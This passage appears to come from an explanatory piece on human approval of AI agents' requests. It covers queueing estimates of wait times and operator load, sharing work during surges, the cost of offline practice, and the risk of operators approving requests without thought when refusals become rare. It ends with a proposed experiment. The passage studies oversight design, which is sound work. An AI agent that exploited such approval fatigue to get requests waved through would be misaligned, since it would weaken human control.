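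Requests also wait longer when each one takes longer to answer. The queueing formula in the first section gives an average wait of about nine minutes before she turns to a request. If she received 48 requests an hour and spent 40 seconds on each, her load would be the same, but the average wait would be about 46 seconds. Substantial requests therefore suit decisions that can safely wait, such as a change to a database that is still working, while an attack that spreads in seconds needs an automatic response.

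If requests doubled to eight an hour, her load would rise to 107%. Her colleague could leave practice and take half of the requests, bringing each person's load to 53%. The colleague would first need several minutes to catch up, so the agents would still need a safe fallback at the start of a surge.

On this schedule, practice, review, feedback and the two extra handovers take 135 minutes, a third of the time she could otherwise spend at the live desk. A busy organisation may be tempted to cancel the practice first, and the Army's experience with Patriot crews shows how long a known training gap can persist.

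The arrangement also depends on how often she has good reason to refuse a request. She handles 18 requests in a shift, so if one in six deserves refusal, she will see three per shift. If the agents improve until only one in 200 does, she will see one about every 11 shifts, and may again start approving requests without thought. Offline practice would then have to provide most of her experience of finding errors, but a simulator cannot include faults that nobody has foreseen.

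None of the experiments above tested this combination. A company could test it by randomly assigning operators to the schedule or to ordinary shifts, then comparing how many unannounced simulated faults each group handled correctly after six months.
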